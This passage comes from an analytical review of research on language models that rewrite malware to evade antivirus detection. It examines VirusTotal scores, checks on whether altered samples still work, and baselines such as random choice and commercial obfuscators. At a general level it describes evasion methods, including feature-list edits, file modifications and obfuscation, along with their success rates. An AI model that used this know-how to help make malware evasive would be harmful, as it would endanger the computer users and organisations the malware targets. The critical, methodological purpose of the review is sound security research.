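Some of the agreement between engines develops after the upload. Zhu and colleagues found that certain engines were especially likely to change their verdict within a week of others making the same change. They caution that this may not be copying, because two vendors may react at different speeds to the same outside blacklist. But when AV-Comparatives challenges vendors about false positives, some reply that the file must be malware because other vendors detect it on a multi-engine scanner. Its *Details of False Alarms* (2025) calls this "copycat behaviour" and says it is becoming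 more common.

The same document shows that shared technology extends into finished products. Eight of the 19 products tested had exactly the same false alarms as at least one other brand. Four brands shared the same seven false alarms, under the same detection names. AV-Comparatives adds that products with the same engine can still behave differently because of their settings, cloud services or delays in passing on new signatures.

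The engines often disagree. *An Analysis of Android Malware* examined 2.47 million malware samples and found that no two engines on VirusTotal both flagged more than 52 percent of them. Malware made without a language model routinely gets past many engines. *AndroTruth* (2025) collected Android malware that experts had described in technical reports. More than 42 engines flagged each sample of one family, while some samples of another family had no detections.

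*AndroTruth* treats a low count as a sign that malware is hard to detect, but it can also mean that the malware is new, rare or confined to one region, so few vendors have come across it. Plenty of human-written malware has as few as five detections out of 70, and that count alone doesn't show that an AI-written sample is well disguised.

VirusTotal results also depend on the kind of file. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared VirusTotal with two other scanners on 67,453 "skills", add-on packages for AI agents. Of the 35,600 packages that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 72.8 percent of the packages that the registry had judged malicious, while one of the other scanners flagged 6.8 percent. The paper attributes this difference to the malware being in bundled code, which antivirus engines are built to recognise. A rate measured on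 Windows programs may be a poor guide to rates for scripts, phone apps or newer kinds of package.

### Do the engines on VirusTotal catch more or less than the products?

VirusTotal results would overstate evasion if its engines were consistently weaker than the products on sale, and understate it if they were stronger. Researchers who have compared the two directly have reached opposite conclusions.

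Zhu and colleagues installed the desktop products of 36 vendors on separate virtual machines. On four different days, they scanned 120 newly obfuscated copies of four ransomware programs and 236 harmless files with each product, and compared the verdicts with those on VirusTotal. The VirusTotal engine caught a larger share of the malware for 25 of the 36 vendors, but the desktop product's alarms were more often correct for 26 of them. Vendors seem to prefer cautious settings on customers' computers, where a false alarm can disrupt work.

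On average across the vendors, the two versions gave different verdicts on 25.4 percent of the files in one set of malware and 29.2 percent in the other. For three vendors, they disagreed on around 90 percent or more of the first set, because the VirusTotal engine detected most of the samples and the desktop product detected none.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the computers were offline during the scans. The team wanted to stop the products from uploading the files to their vendors, but many products depend on a cloud service. When the team repeated the scans with an internet connection, 23 of the 36 products gave the same results, and nine of the other 13 caught more malware. The gap between the desktop and VirusTotal versions narrowed, though the VirusTotal engines still caught more overall.

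*A Comparative Analysis of VirusTotal and Desktop Antivirus Detection Capabilities* (2022) found instead that engines on VirusTotal generally detect less than the desktop products. It attributes this mainly to the VirusTotal engines' lack of cloud-based detection. If so, keeping the desktop products offline would remove their main advantage, which would explain part of the conflict with Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, but not with the repeat that used an internet connection. The explanation also can't apply to every engine, since VirusTotal lists cloud interaction among the special settings that vendors choose for its service. Perhaps the mix of engines with and without a cloud connection changed between the two studies, or the malware was of a kind that cloud services handle better.

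An older comparison narrowly supports Zhu and colleagues. Algaith, Gashi and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products*, collected 3,605 Windows malware samples on decoy computers in late 2013. Every day for a month, they tested the samples collected so far on nine full products and on the same vendors' VirusTotal engines. The VirusTotal engine had the higher detection rate for seven of the nine vendors, but the overall difference was small. Across almost a million pairs of verdicts, the full products missed 1.5 percent and the VirusTotal engines missed 1.3 percent.

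Some full products began to detect a sample up to 23 days after the same vendor's VirusTotal engine did. Algaith and colleagues suspect that vendors test new signatures on VirusTotal to check for false alarms before customers receive them. VirusTotal's mention of beta signatures fits this idea.

Zhu and colleagues' malware is the most relevant to language-model studies, because it was freshly altered and no engine had seen it before. Taken at face value, their result implies that VirusTotal tends to understate how often such files get past a desktop scan. But the 120 samples came from only four programs and two obfuscation tools. Many engines on VirusTotal also flagged harmless files processed with the same tools, so part of their advantage over desktop scanners probably came from flagging the obfuscation itself. If Unit 42 is right that a language model's rewrites look like ordinary code,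 the engines might not flag them for obfuscation, and the advantage could disappear.

Whether a vendor's VirusTotal version or its full product detects more also depends on the vendor. In Algaith and colleagues' study, one full product caught everything its VirusTotal version caught, plus 60 samples that the VirusTotal version never caught. TheTask matters too. Zhu and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier research on phishing addresses, in which vendors' scanners on VirusTotal found fewer dangerous sites than the standalone versions. No general correction can turn a VirusTotal evasion rate into one for desktop products. These comparisons also concern how much malware each version catches, whereas evasion studies depend on how far a rewrite lowers that figure. An engine that is stricter on VirusTotal can lose either more or less of its detection than the desktop version when the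 code changes.

### Claims that a VirusTotal score can carry

A careful report of a VirusTotal result might read: "On March 3, 41 of 58 engines flagged the original and 12 of the same 58 flagged the rewritten file." The data fully support that sentence, which gives a date, uses the same engines for both files and leaves out engines that returned no verdict. If scans on the next two days agree, the researcher can also rule out most short-lived reversals. With many files and a separate result for each engine, the study can estimate how much a type of rewriting lowers static detection on VirusTotal at that time. That estimate is useful, particularly to vendors whose engines show the largest drop.

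Showing that the drop came from the quality of the disguise takes more work. Some engines may have been recognizing only exact copies of the original, as with Unit 42's phishing script. Part of the drop may also have occurred because the variant was new, an advantage that fades as vendors receive copies. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of newly made variants, the engines caught more on the last day than on the first. Testing an equally new file, made from the same malware by a much simpler change, would help separate the effect of the disguise's quality from that of newness.

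A low VirusTotal score can't show that an attack would succeed. The engines return a verdict on the file, and no customer's product monitors what happens when it runs. In AV-Comparatives' test of consumer products, the defences beyond the offline scan cut the average miss rate by more than eight percentage points. The 0.2-point difference between full products and VirusTotal engines in Algaith and colleagues' study is negligible by comparison. Virus Bulletin made a similar objection in 2015 to a researcher who seemed to suggest that antivirus software is trivial to bypass. It accepted that malware authors could easily alter the outer layers of their files to defeat heuristic signatures, but it didn't accept that this made the whole defence easy to beat.

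A high score doesn't guarantee that customers are protected either, because a vendor's installed product can miss a file that its VirusTotal engine detects. In Zhu and colleagues' offline scans, three vendors' desktop products missed ransomware that their VirusTotal engines caught.

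## Did the samples still work as malware?

A language model can get malware past a scanner by breaking the malware, because a program that no longer encrypts files or steals passwords may contain nothing harmful to detect. An evasion rate therefore measures danger only if the variants are functional samples, meaning they run and still do the same harm as the original.

Suppose a model makes 100 malware variants, of which 60 work and 40 are broken, and a detector misses 24 of the working ones and 36 of the broken ones. A researcher who counts all 100 will report an evasion rate of 60 percent. Among the working samples, the rate is 24 ÷ 60, or 40 percent, and only 24 of the model's 100 attempts produced working malware that evaded detection. Counting broken samples can also make the evasion rate too low, because a static scan may flag a broken program that still contains recognizable code.

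### Compiling and starting

The weakest published check is whether the rewritten code compiles. Compilers reject code with syntax errors or missing parts, but they accept a program that does nothing useful.

*When GANs meet LLMs*, by Dondapati, Gurram and Botacin, shows that AI-written malware can compile without working. They had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, write five versions of each of ten malware components, and combined the versions into complete programs. More than 120,000 combinations compiled, but only about 5,600 (less than 5 percent) ran in a sandbox without crashing and carried out the intended actions. When they asked for ten versions of each component, every version of one component compiled, but only 4 percent of them did their job.

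An earlier study used the older GPT-3 and ten versions of each component. It produced fewer than 10,000 programs that compiled and 4,820 that worked. Copilot produced more than ten times as many programs that compiled, but only 16 percent more that worked.

Compile rates are a poor measure for ordinary software too. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026), researchers let models write longer answers. The share of answers that were cut off fell by 17 to 30 percentage points, but the compile rate rose by at most 1.3 points. Malformed code from the model caused only 18 to 19 percent of the compile failures, and most of the rest came from the test setup.

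Models can also use a compiler's error messages to fix their code. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found that access to a compiler raised the compilation rate for ordinary programs by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and one model reached 99.9 percent. If almost every sample compiles, checking for compilation no longer separates working samples from broken ones.

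Saha and Shukla count an attempt as successful when it yields an executable file. Their programs are in Python, where many mistakes appear only when the faulty line runs, so packaging a script as an executable is even weaker evidence that it works than compiling would be in other languages. Saha and Shukla also ran the programs, which is a better check, but in sandboxes without a network connection. A program meant to send stolen files to an attacker can't send them from such a sandbox, even if its code is correct.

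A somewhat stronger check is whether the file starts. Kamol, Hong and colleagues report in *LLM-Guided Adversarial Executable Malware Generation* that all 100 altered files they tested ran in a sandbox. A file that starts and then quits without doing anything could pass this check.

*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) tested each kind of change on harmless files before using it on malware, and rejected any change that stopped a file from running. It used harmless files because malware may behave differently when it detects a sandbox. This test removes changes that break files in general, but malware often has an unusual internal structure and can be broken by a change that an ordinary program would survive. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which presents the evasion tool Malguise, traced most of the tool's failures to such structures.

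### Comparing behaviour

Several studies compare system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or contact a server. Researchers run the original and the variant in a sandbox, record the calls in order, and measure how similar the two lists are.

*LLMalMorph* uses the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both lists, allowing other calls in between. The similarity score is

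length of the longest shared series ÷ number of calls the original made.

Suppose the original opens a file, reads it, encrypts the data, writes the result and deletes the file. If the variant skips only the encryption, the shared series has four calls and the score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Extra calls in the variant don't lower the score, since a rewrite may reasonably add some. To pass, a variant must score at least 0.96, so if the original makes 100 calls, the variant must make at least 96 of them in the same order.

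The four missing calls could be essential, such as those that send the stolen data. A variant could also make all the right calls but write nonsense into the files. But a working variant can also fail the test because it reaches the same result through different calls. Some of the rewriting instructions in *LLMalMorph* were meant to change which Windows functions the malware calls, so the test penalizes the model for following them.

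The researchers chose a threshold of 0.96 after comparing detailed sandbox reports for selected variants and originals. Below that score, behaviour had often changed. But they say most variants that kept the key behaviours scored 0.96 or lower, which suggests that the threshold rejects many working variants.

Malware doesn't behave identically every time it runs, which makes it harder to compare an altered program with its original. *Tarallo* (2025) ran each original and each altered program five times and found that 89 percent of the altered programs kept their function. The paper suggests that chance may have caused some of the remaining differences.

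*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* and *PhantomCall* (2026), neither of which uses a language model to alter malware, account for this variation between runs. The researchers ran each original twice and measured the difference between the two runs. They set the tolerance so that only about one original in 200 exceeded it between its own two runs. In *PhantomCall*, 147 of 1,706 evasive samples (8.6 percent) failed this test. Of these, 83 made fewer than 20 calls, although their originals had made at least 20 in both runs. Those 83 probably crashed or quit early, and some might have passed a check of only whether the file starts.

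This tolerance may be too loose. In a group of 300 originals, the two or three most erratic ones effectively set the tolerance for all the others, so a badly damaged variant of a steady program could pass.

Besides system calls, a full sandbox report shows which files the program created, which settings it changed and which servers it tried to reach, so a matching report is better evidence than a matching list of calls. But malware may hide its behaviour from a sandbox. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) cites measurements in which 40 to 80 percent of malware used at least one technique to avoid analysis or stop early. If the original and the variant both quit as soon as they detect the sandbox, their reports will match even if the model has destroyed the harmful code. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion*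 (2026) reports behaviours of known malware families that ordinary sandbox runs had not revealed.

The strongest check is whether the variant achieves the harmful result. For ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, researchers could put test files on an isolated computer and see whether the variant makes them unreadable and whether the attacker's key restores them. For a password stealer, they could plant a password and see whether it reaches a server they control. But a variant that works on the test computer may fail on one with a different setup.

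*LLMalMorph* reports no test of this kind. Such tests are rare, probably partly because they take a lot of resources. Even the simpler comparison in *PhantomCall* needed three sandbox runs per sample, and the researchers limited it to 300 samples per setting.

### How many of the 618 rewritten programs passed

*LLMalMorph* used a model with 22 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card, to rewrite ten Windows malware programs. The model rewrote one function (a self-contained piece of code) at a time, and the researchers saved a variant after each, so the fifth variant in a series contains the four rewritten functions from the fourth variant plus one more. Rewriting 103 functions in six ways produced 618 variants, which are too closely related to count as 618 independent tests.

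An expert repaired the code that did not compile, spending an average of 1.3 minutes on each of the 618. The expert corrected syntax and project settings and restored code the model had replaced with placeholders, but tried not to change the program's logic. If the model gave no usable code after five retries, the team kept the original function. For one program, the team abandoned the first file it chose and had the model rewrite another. The final collection therefore contains only variants that compile, and the results reflect the work of both a model and an expert. Models with access to a compiler could probably do much of this repair now, though a repaired program may still behave differently from the original.

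On VirusTotal, 449 of the variants had a lower detection ratio than their originals, but the drop was often modest. For the program Fungus, the ratio fell from 73.6 percent to an average of 63.2 percent.

The researchers calculated how many of the variants with reduced detection passed the similarity test:

| Program | Type | Original's detection ratio | Variants made | Share of variants with reduced detection that passed |
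|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPetya | Ransomware | 62.5% | 54 | 85.7% |
| Exeinfector | Virus | 72.0% | 24 | 75.0% |
| HiddenVNC | Remote control | 76.5% | 72 | 75.0% |
| Dexter | Payment-card theft | 83.0% | 72 | 66.7% |
| RansomWar | Ransomware | 65.7% | 54 | 55.6% |
| Prosto | Data theft | 62.0% | 84 | 41.7% |
| Predator | Data theft | 58.8% | 54 | 36.7% |
| Fungus | General crimeware | 73.6% | 54 | 31.5% |
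| Babuk | Ransomware | 71.8% | 66 | 30.0% |
| Conti | Ransomware | 65.3% | 84 | 19.6% |

The paper emphasizes the four programs for which at least 66 percent of variants passed. It gives no total for all ten programs, but its percentages imply that between 227 and 237 of the 449 variants with a lower detection ratio passed, or about half. So although 72.7 percent of the 618 variants had a lower detection ratio, only about 37 or 38 percent both had a lower ratio and passed the test.

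RedPetya's high score is limited evidence that its variants still worked. This ransomware forces the computer to restart, then encrypts the disk's index of files before Windows loads. The test relied on a record of calls to Windows, which can't cover that step, so it could pass a variant that no longer does the main damage.

The low scores are also uncertain because the researchers don't report comparing two runs of the same original program. Some variants may have failed because the program's behavior naturally varies from run to run.

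Conti's results suggest that this wasn't the main problem there. The researchers calculated the pass rate twice, once for variants with reduced detection on VirusTotal and once for those with reduced detection on another scanning service. The percentages correspond to 9 of 46 variants and 35 of 79. At most 9 of those 35 had reduced detection on VirusTotal, so at least 26 were among the 38 variants whose VirusTotal ratio did not fall. This means at least 68 percent of the variants without a reduction on VirusTotal passed, compared with 20 percent of those with one.

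The rewriting that lowered detection is a likelier main cause of failure than random variation, because it could also have damaged the program. Random variation should have made the variants without a reduction fail about as often. Variants late in a series contain more rewritten code, so both lower detection and damage have more chances to occur. The researchers say that changes to critical functions in Conti reduced detection but impaired functionality. Without the similarity test, all 46 variants would have looked like successes, though 37 no longer behaved closely enough like the original.

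The evasion rate of "up to 91%" against a research classifier comes from one kind of rewriting applied to Babuk, where ten of eleven variants evaded detection. Each variant contains the changes from the variants before it, so a single early change that allowed evasion could account for nearly all ten successes. Across all six kinds of rewriting and the four programs whose originals the classifier had flagged, 54 of 276 variants evaded it, or about 20 percent. The paper doesn't report how many of those 54 still worked.

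### The same programs altered without a language model

The researchers also ran Malguise on the four programs that the classifier had flagged. Malguise makes small edits to the finished program and searches for a version that a chosen classifier will miss. It needs neither a language model nor the source code. It made one variant of each program, and three of the four evaded the classifier. These are the detection ratios on VirusTotal:

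| Program | Original | Malguise's variant | Average of the language model's variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 73.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Dexter | 83.0% | 78.2% | 72.2% |
| Conti | 65.3% | 66.7% | 63.7% |
| Babuk | 71.8% | 72.7% | 70.3% |

The language model's variants had lower detection ratios for three of the programs, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, which *LLMalMorph* calls a marginal improvement. With about 70 engines, the differences for Conti and Babuk were roughly two engines each. The language model had a clear advantage only for Dexter, and that comparison is between one file and the average of 72. Malguise had been tuned to the research classifier, not to VirusTotal's engines, so its VirusTotal results may not be its best.

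The comparison includes no test of whether the four Malguise variants still work. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, by Malguise's developers, tested a random tenth of the samples that had evaded each research classifier and found that more than 91 percent kept their behaviour. For an earlier tool, the same test found only about 40 to 50 percent, so methods without a language model can break programs just as often.

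Malguise's 91 percent is much higher than the rate of about half for the language model's variants, but Malguise's test allows for variation between runs, while the 0.96 threshold does not. Some difference is still to be expected, because a language model replaces whole functions and has many more chances to make a mistake.

### Evasion rates without a working file

In some studies, there is no file to test. Many research classifiers judge a program only by a list of its features, such as the Windows functions it uses or the permissions a phone app requests. Researchers can edit the list and give it directly to the classifier. This is quick, but it may be impossible to build a working program that matches the edited list.

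Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025), in *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, report evasion rates of up to 97 percent. One language model adds features to an app's feature list, and another judges whether the result still looks malicious. Once the second model accepts the list, the researchers pass it to the classifier. Their procedure does not include rebuilding the app.

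The paper argues that the malware keeps its function because the model only adds features and never removes any. This restriction is sensible, but somebody would still have to build the altered app, install it and see whether it works. The 97 percent evasion rate was measured on lists of features, and the rate for working apps could be much lower.

Kamol and colleagues measured how much evasion is lost when edited feature lists are turned into real files. They used a standard statistical method to find which features most influenced the EMBER classifier and edited the lists accordingly. Of the edited lists, 87.2 percent evaded detection. Language models then changed real files to match the lists. When the researchers extracted the features again from those files, the evasion rate was 55.1 percent, because the files had not reproduced the intended features closely enough.

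The 87.2 percent rate for edited lists shows what the statistical method could do, and only the 55.1 percent rate for real files includes the language models' work. An older tool that the researchers used for comparison scored 71.4 percent, between the two.

Dondapati and colleagues trained GANs, pairs of neural networks that learn by competing with each other, to edit lists of malware features until they evaded a detector. When the GANs could make any change, the lists evaded detection at least 97 percent of the time. But for about 80 percent of programs and 99 percent of libraries (files of shared code), the GANs had removed features that the malware might need to run. When the researchers prohibited removals, the evasion rate fell to about 70 percent for programs and 20 to 30 percent for libraries.

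The researchers then took programs that had passed their functionality test and prompted Copilot to write code that would add the desired features without breaking the malware. After three rounds, evasion had risen by 22, 44 and 54 percent for the three GANs. These results were well below the theoretical rates, partly because Copilot failed to produce compilable code for at least one function the GAN had selected in 60 to 99 percent of the samples.

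The effect on VirusTotal was smaller still. After two rounds, the average number of engines that flagged a program fell from 48 to 47, from 56 to 55 and from 54 to 46 for the three GANs. These averages exclude programs that were evasive from the start. Results varied widely, with some programs losing about 20 detections in a single round and others gaining some. An attacker could generate thousands of variants and use only the best, so the averages understate what a patient attacker might achieve. They do describe the typical program, though, which most engines still flagged.

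### How reliably could models write the code?

The studies above used older models, and newer ones may break fewer programs. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) has some early evidence of this. The security company asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for a short script to detect whether it was running on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), a check malware often makes to avoid analysis. A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer.

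GPT-4's scripts passed 10 of 20 runs in one virtual environment and 3 of 20 in another. GPT-3.5-Turbo's scripts passed 12 of 20 in the first and 2 of 20 in the second. Each model's scripts passed 18 of 20 runs on a physical computer, but a script that always answered "no" when checking for a virtual environment would have passed there too. Netskope concluded that the code was too unreliable for real attacks.

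In a preliminary test, GPT-5's scripts passed 18 of 20 runs in the environment where GPT-4's had passed only 3. That difference is too large to be chance, so GPT-4's failures in 2025 don't show what later models can do. But the task was to write one small supporting function, which is much easier than writing or rewriting a complete malicious program.

Netskope also asked GPT-5 for a script that would do direct harm. The model wrote a safer version that did not do what the company had asked for. Such a script could run without errors and get past antivirus software, so a study that checked only those two things would count it as successful malware.

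## Would older methods without a language model have done as well?

An evasion rate can be credited to a language model only if the rate would have been lower without the model. "Without the model" can mean several things, and each gives a different baseline.

| Comparison | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The untouched original | The detector already missed this malware |
| The original rebuilt with no deliberate change | Any new file would have evaded the detector |
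| The same changes chosen at random | The changes did the work, whoever chose them |
| An ordinary obfuscation tool | Attackers could already do this automatically |
| A person given equal time | Ordinary skill and effort would have been enough |

An evasion rate overstates the effect of altering malware if the detector already missed some of the original files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that the EMBER classifier missed 92.5 percent of the altered files in one collection and 93.5 percent in the other. But EMBER had missed 57.9 percent of the first collection and only 26.2 percent of the second before anyone altered them, so the alterations added about 35 percentage points in one case and 67 in the other. One of the automated tools also returned 502 files unchanged. The researchers noticed and rejected these files. Otherwise, any that EMBER already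 missed would have counted as successful evasions.

Researchers rebuild an original by compiling its source code again, or by opening the finished file in their editing software and saving it. The new file has a new hash, so it evades a signature that matches only exact copies. *MAB-Malware* (2020), which used no language model, tested 1,000 malicious files on the static scanners of three commercial products. Changing a single byte got 33 files past one product, 32 past another and 3 past the third. These numbers are small, but the malware was well known, and most engines on VirusTotal already flagged it.

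Editing software could also raise or lower detection by itself. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* found that a library common in this research made unnecessary changes to the files it saved. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the same library left recognizable traces. Without a rebuilt original for comparison, researchers would attribute the software's effects to the model.

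### The missing starting point of the 89.92 percent

In a five-page paper that He and colleagues presented at a software-testing conference in June 2025, the language model's only task was to choose from seven ready-made file changes.

The researchers measured the 98.62 percent evasion rate against the research classifier MalConv using 2,036 malicious files, all of which MalConv had flagged in their original form. The average miss rate of 89.92 percent on VirusTotal lacks a comparable baseline. The researchers uploaded 500 altered files that had already evaded MalConv, but they don't report how many of the originals each engine would have flagged.

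The best of the 12 engines missed 80.36 percent of the altered files, and the worst missed all 500. The changes could have worked every time against the worst engine, or that engine, as configured on VirusTotal, could have missed much of this malware even before the changes. Scanning the 500 originals would have shown which explanation was right.

He and colleagues chose the 12 engines from VirusTotal's 70 or so by reading the vendors' technical papers and picking products that use machine learning for static detection, leaving out those that rely on behaviour. That suits a study of attacks on machine learning, but the chosen engines probably resemble MalConv more than the others do, so files that evaded MalConv were more likely to evade them too. The average covers only this kind of engine, so it doesn't represent commercial antivirus software in general.

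An older experiment shows how much the missing comparisons can matter. In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020), Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues uploaded 200 malicious files to VirusTotal in three forms: unaltered, with random content added, and with added content that a search program had optimized to evade a research classifier. Neither alteration involved a language model. On average, 46.56 of 70 engines flagged the originals, 40.80 flagged the files with random additions, and 34.50 flagged the optimized ones.

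The researchers also gave separate results for nine leading products, without naming them. The table below converts their detection rates into miss rates.

| Product | Original | Random addition | Optimized addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 17.6% | 29.4% | 47.0% |
| Product P | 6.5% | 14.5% | 69.5% |
| Product Q | 15.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Product R | 16.5% | 21.0% | 27.0% |

The search program's optimization accounts for at most 17.6 points of the 47 percent evasion rate in the paper's last column. Another 17.6 points were there before any change, and a random addition accounts for the other 11.8. The last column alone would not show this breakdown. The figure for optimization is probably too high, because the optimized files also received a different kind of material from the random ones.

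The results also differed sharply between products, which the averages don't show. Optimization accounted for nearly all of the improvement against product P, but a random addition did almost as well as an optimized one against product Q. Without the same breakdown for He and colleagues' 12 engines, nobody can tell which engines behaved like P and which like Q.

### Choosing at random

He and colleagues do not report testing a program that picked at random from the same menu, with the same number of tries against the same detector. They compared five language models as choosers, so adding a random chooser would have taken little extra work.

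They also found that raising the query limit from one to ten increased the evasion rate against MalConv from 43.5 percent to 99 percent. They used 200 files and averaged the results over three runs.

If each try had an independent 43.5 percent chance of success, the success rate would have been 68 percent after two tries and 82 percent after three. The measured rates were 76.6 and 94.0 percent. The higher rates could mean that the model learned from the feedback, which included its last two choices and how far each had lowered MalConv's score, but they don't prove it.

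But a program that picks changes at random can also beat independent retries if it never repeats a change. Suppose that three of the seven changes always defeat the classifier and the other four never do. The chance that the program's first two picks both fail is 4/7 × 3/6, or 29 percent, so it succeeds within two tries 71 percent of the time.

| Limit on queries | Language model, measured | Random order, invented example |
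|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% | 42.9% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 71.4% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 100% |

A rise this steep doesn't require skill, but the close match is no evidence that a random program would have done as well. The example assumes three effective changes because that number fits the first row, and the paper doesn't report how often each change works alone.

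MalConv is also an unusually easy target. In *MERLIN*, Quertier, Marais and colleagues (2022) used trial and error, without a language model, to train a program to alter malware. In the final test on 500 files, the program evaded MalConv every time by repeating the same kind of change, so a fixed rule would also have scored 100 percent. The researchers called MalConv easy to evade and moved on to other detectors.

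Several earlier studies compared a program trained to choose changes to malware files with one that chose at random, and the random one often did nearly as well. Anderson and colleagues trained a separate program for each of four groups of malware and allowed up to ten changes per file. The trained programs evaded a research classifier 24, 19, 12 and 10 percent of the time, compared with 23, 18, 9 and 9 percent for random choice. With 200 test files in each group, chance alone could explain all four differences.

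On VirusTotal, random choice looked even better. In the group with the most varied malware, a median of 54 out of 65 engines flagged the original files. The median fell to 26 for files altered by the trained program and 16 for files altered at random. Randomly altered files also had fewer detections in two of the other three groups. Some files may have lost detections because the changes broke them. The researchers checked ten variants, and two did not run properly.

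*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* reports that its best trained program evaded the EMBER classifier 53.84 percent of the time on 2,000 test files. Choosing changes at random, with up to 50 per file, succeeded 36.88 percent of the time. Training added about 17 points, but random choice alone achieved two-thirds of the final rate. The trained program had scored 90.38 percent on the files used to tune it, so much of its success did not carry over to new files. The method from He and colleagues showed no such drop, scoring 99 percent on the 200 files used for tuning and 98.62 percent on the full set.

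*MAB-Malware* compared different methods of choosing from the same set of file modifications. Its own learning method beat random choice by a wide margin against MalConv and EMBER, while another learning method barely improved on random choice. Against two of the three commercial products, its own method's lead over random choice shrank to 8 or 9 points. Against the third, random choice took longer but caught up by the end.

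Good choices can also matter against commercial products. In Quertier and colleagues' experiments, one learning method evaded a leading product 30 percent of the time, and another method evaded it 70 percent of the time. They used only 50 test files, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

So we can't assume that random choice would have matched the language model. In these experiments, the benefit of choosing well ranged from nothing to a great deal, depending on the detector and the learning method. The engines in He and colleagues' study all use machine learning, and *MAB-Malware* suggests that good choices help most against such detectors. A random-choice test on the same 2,036 files would measure how much the language model's choices helped, which we can now only guess.

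### Fewer tries and working files

He and colleagues compared their method with ten earlier attacks, none of which used a language model. They ran all ten against MalConv on the same files, and the evasion rates ranged from 41.29 to 99.22 percent. The language model method came second, 0.6 percentage points (about 12 files) behind the top attack.

The researchers argue that their method is nonetheless better because it needs far fewer queries. It sent MalConv 8,808 queries, or about 4 per file, while the top attack sent 30,789, or about 15 per file. Of the other nine attacks, eight needed between 22,203 and 41,907 queries and one needed 73,624. Needing fewer queries could matter in practice, because a security service may block someone who submits hundreds of slightly different files.

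All of the language model's altered files still ran, compared with 97 percent for the top attack. If broken files evade detection as often as working ones, the top attack produced a working, evasive file for about 96 percent of the originals, and the language model did so for 98.6 percent. Three of the earlier attacks also kept every file running, but the best of those evaded MalConv only 83.24 percent of the time. The language model increased file size by 46 percent on average, while the top attack made files almost five times as large.

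On these measures combined, the language model beat every earlier attack in the comparison. But the test of whether files still worked was weak, because He and colleagues checked only that the files ran in a sandbox.

The query counts are also hard to interpret. Demetrio and colleagues designed two of the ten attacks to continue after the first success and look for a smaller alteration. If He and colleagues ran them that way, the counts include work that the language model never attempted. The language model's prompt also contained examples of earlier successful evasions, which somebody had to query a detector to find. He and colleagues don't say whether the 8,808 queries include those earlier queries. They also don't explain why, in the smaller experiment, a limit of one query for each of 200 files led to 457 queries.

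Researchers who rerun a competitor's method may also get a lower evasion rate than its developers did. *MAB-Malware* reported a rate of 97.72 percent against MalConv, but the same method reached only 82 percent in He and colleagues' comparison. The malware and settings differed, so both figures may be right. But the gap of almost 16 points is larger than the differences between several of the attacks they compared.

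The study leaves out one strong competitor, a tool without a language model that its first author, Shuai He, had published a year earlier. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that this tool evaded two commercial products more than 90 percent of the time. Those rates are not directly comparable with the 89.92 percent average, but they make it hard to argue that commercial engines were safe from this kind of attack before language models.

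The older tool had to learn by trial and error before it could choose well, and Anderson and colleagues allowed each of their programs 50,000 trial changes for training. The language model that He and colleagues used needed no special training, which is convenient for an attacker facing a new detector, but a random chooser needs none either. The comparison with ten elaborate attacks supports the claim that the model chooses efficiently, but it doesn't support the claim that random guessing would have needed many more than four tries per file.

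### Ordinary obfuscation as the yardstick

Published comparisons between models that rewrite code and ordinary tools are limited. Unit 42 compared the randomness of the resulting text but not the detection rates. *LLMalMorph* compared its variants with those of an older automated tool on only four programs and found a marginal improvement.

Zhu and colleagues' study of VirusTotal is a better guide to what ordinary tools can do, although the researchers were testing antivirus engines, not comparing ways to evade them. They made 120 new files from four known ransomware programs, 60 with each of two commercial obfuscators, which software companies also use to protect their code from copying. They ran every file on a virtual machine and confirmed that it still did harm. They then had 65 engines scan the files every day for about three months.

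By the last day, 49 of the 65 engines caught nearly every file from one obfuscator, but only 16 did so for the other. Both sets of files came from the same four programs, so the choice of obfuscator probably explains most of the difference.

Suppose that a language model rewrites the same four programs and that 30 of the 65 engines catch nearly every variant. The model looks like a serious new threat compared with the first obfuscator, but it does worse than the second, which anyone can buy. A researcher could report either comparison accurately, but the stronger obfuscator is the fairer baseline because a real attacker would use whichever tool works best.

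Many engines evidently treat obfuscation itself as suspicious, so a high detection rate on obfuscated malware doesn't always mean that they recognized the malware. Zhu and colleagues also obfuscated two harmless programs, a text editor and a small sorting program, to make 80 files. About 75 percent of the engines flagged at least some of these files, and about 25 percent flagged more than 70 percent of them. The engines raised almost no false alarms on 156 unobfuscated harmless programs.

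Demetrio and colleagues found a similar result with two research classifiers. They used a common tool to wrap 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless programs in an outer layer. Both classifiers then rated the harmless programs as more likely to be malicious, while their scores for the malicious ones changed little. The tool therefore gives an attacker almost no help against detectors like these, so a language model that outperforms it has shown little more than an improvement over unmodified malware.

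A language model can evade antivirus better than an obfuscator just by leaving none of the obfuscator's marks in the code. That would help an attacker, and it fits Unit 42's argument that a model's rewrites look like code a programmer wrote. But a programmer rewriting the code by hand would have the same advantage, and a simple script might too.

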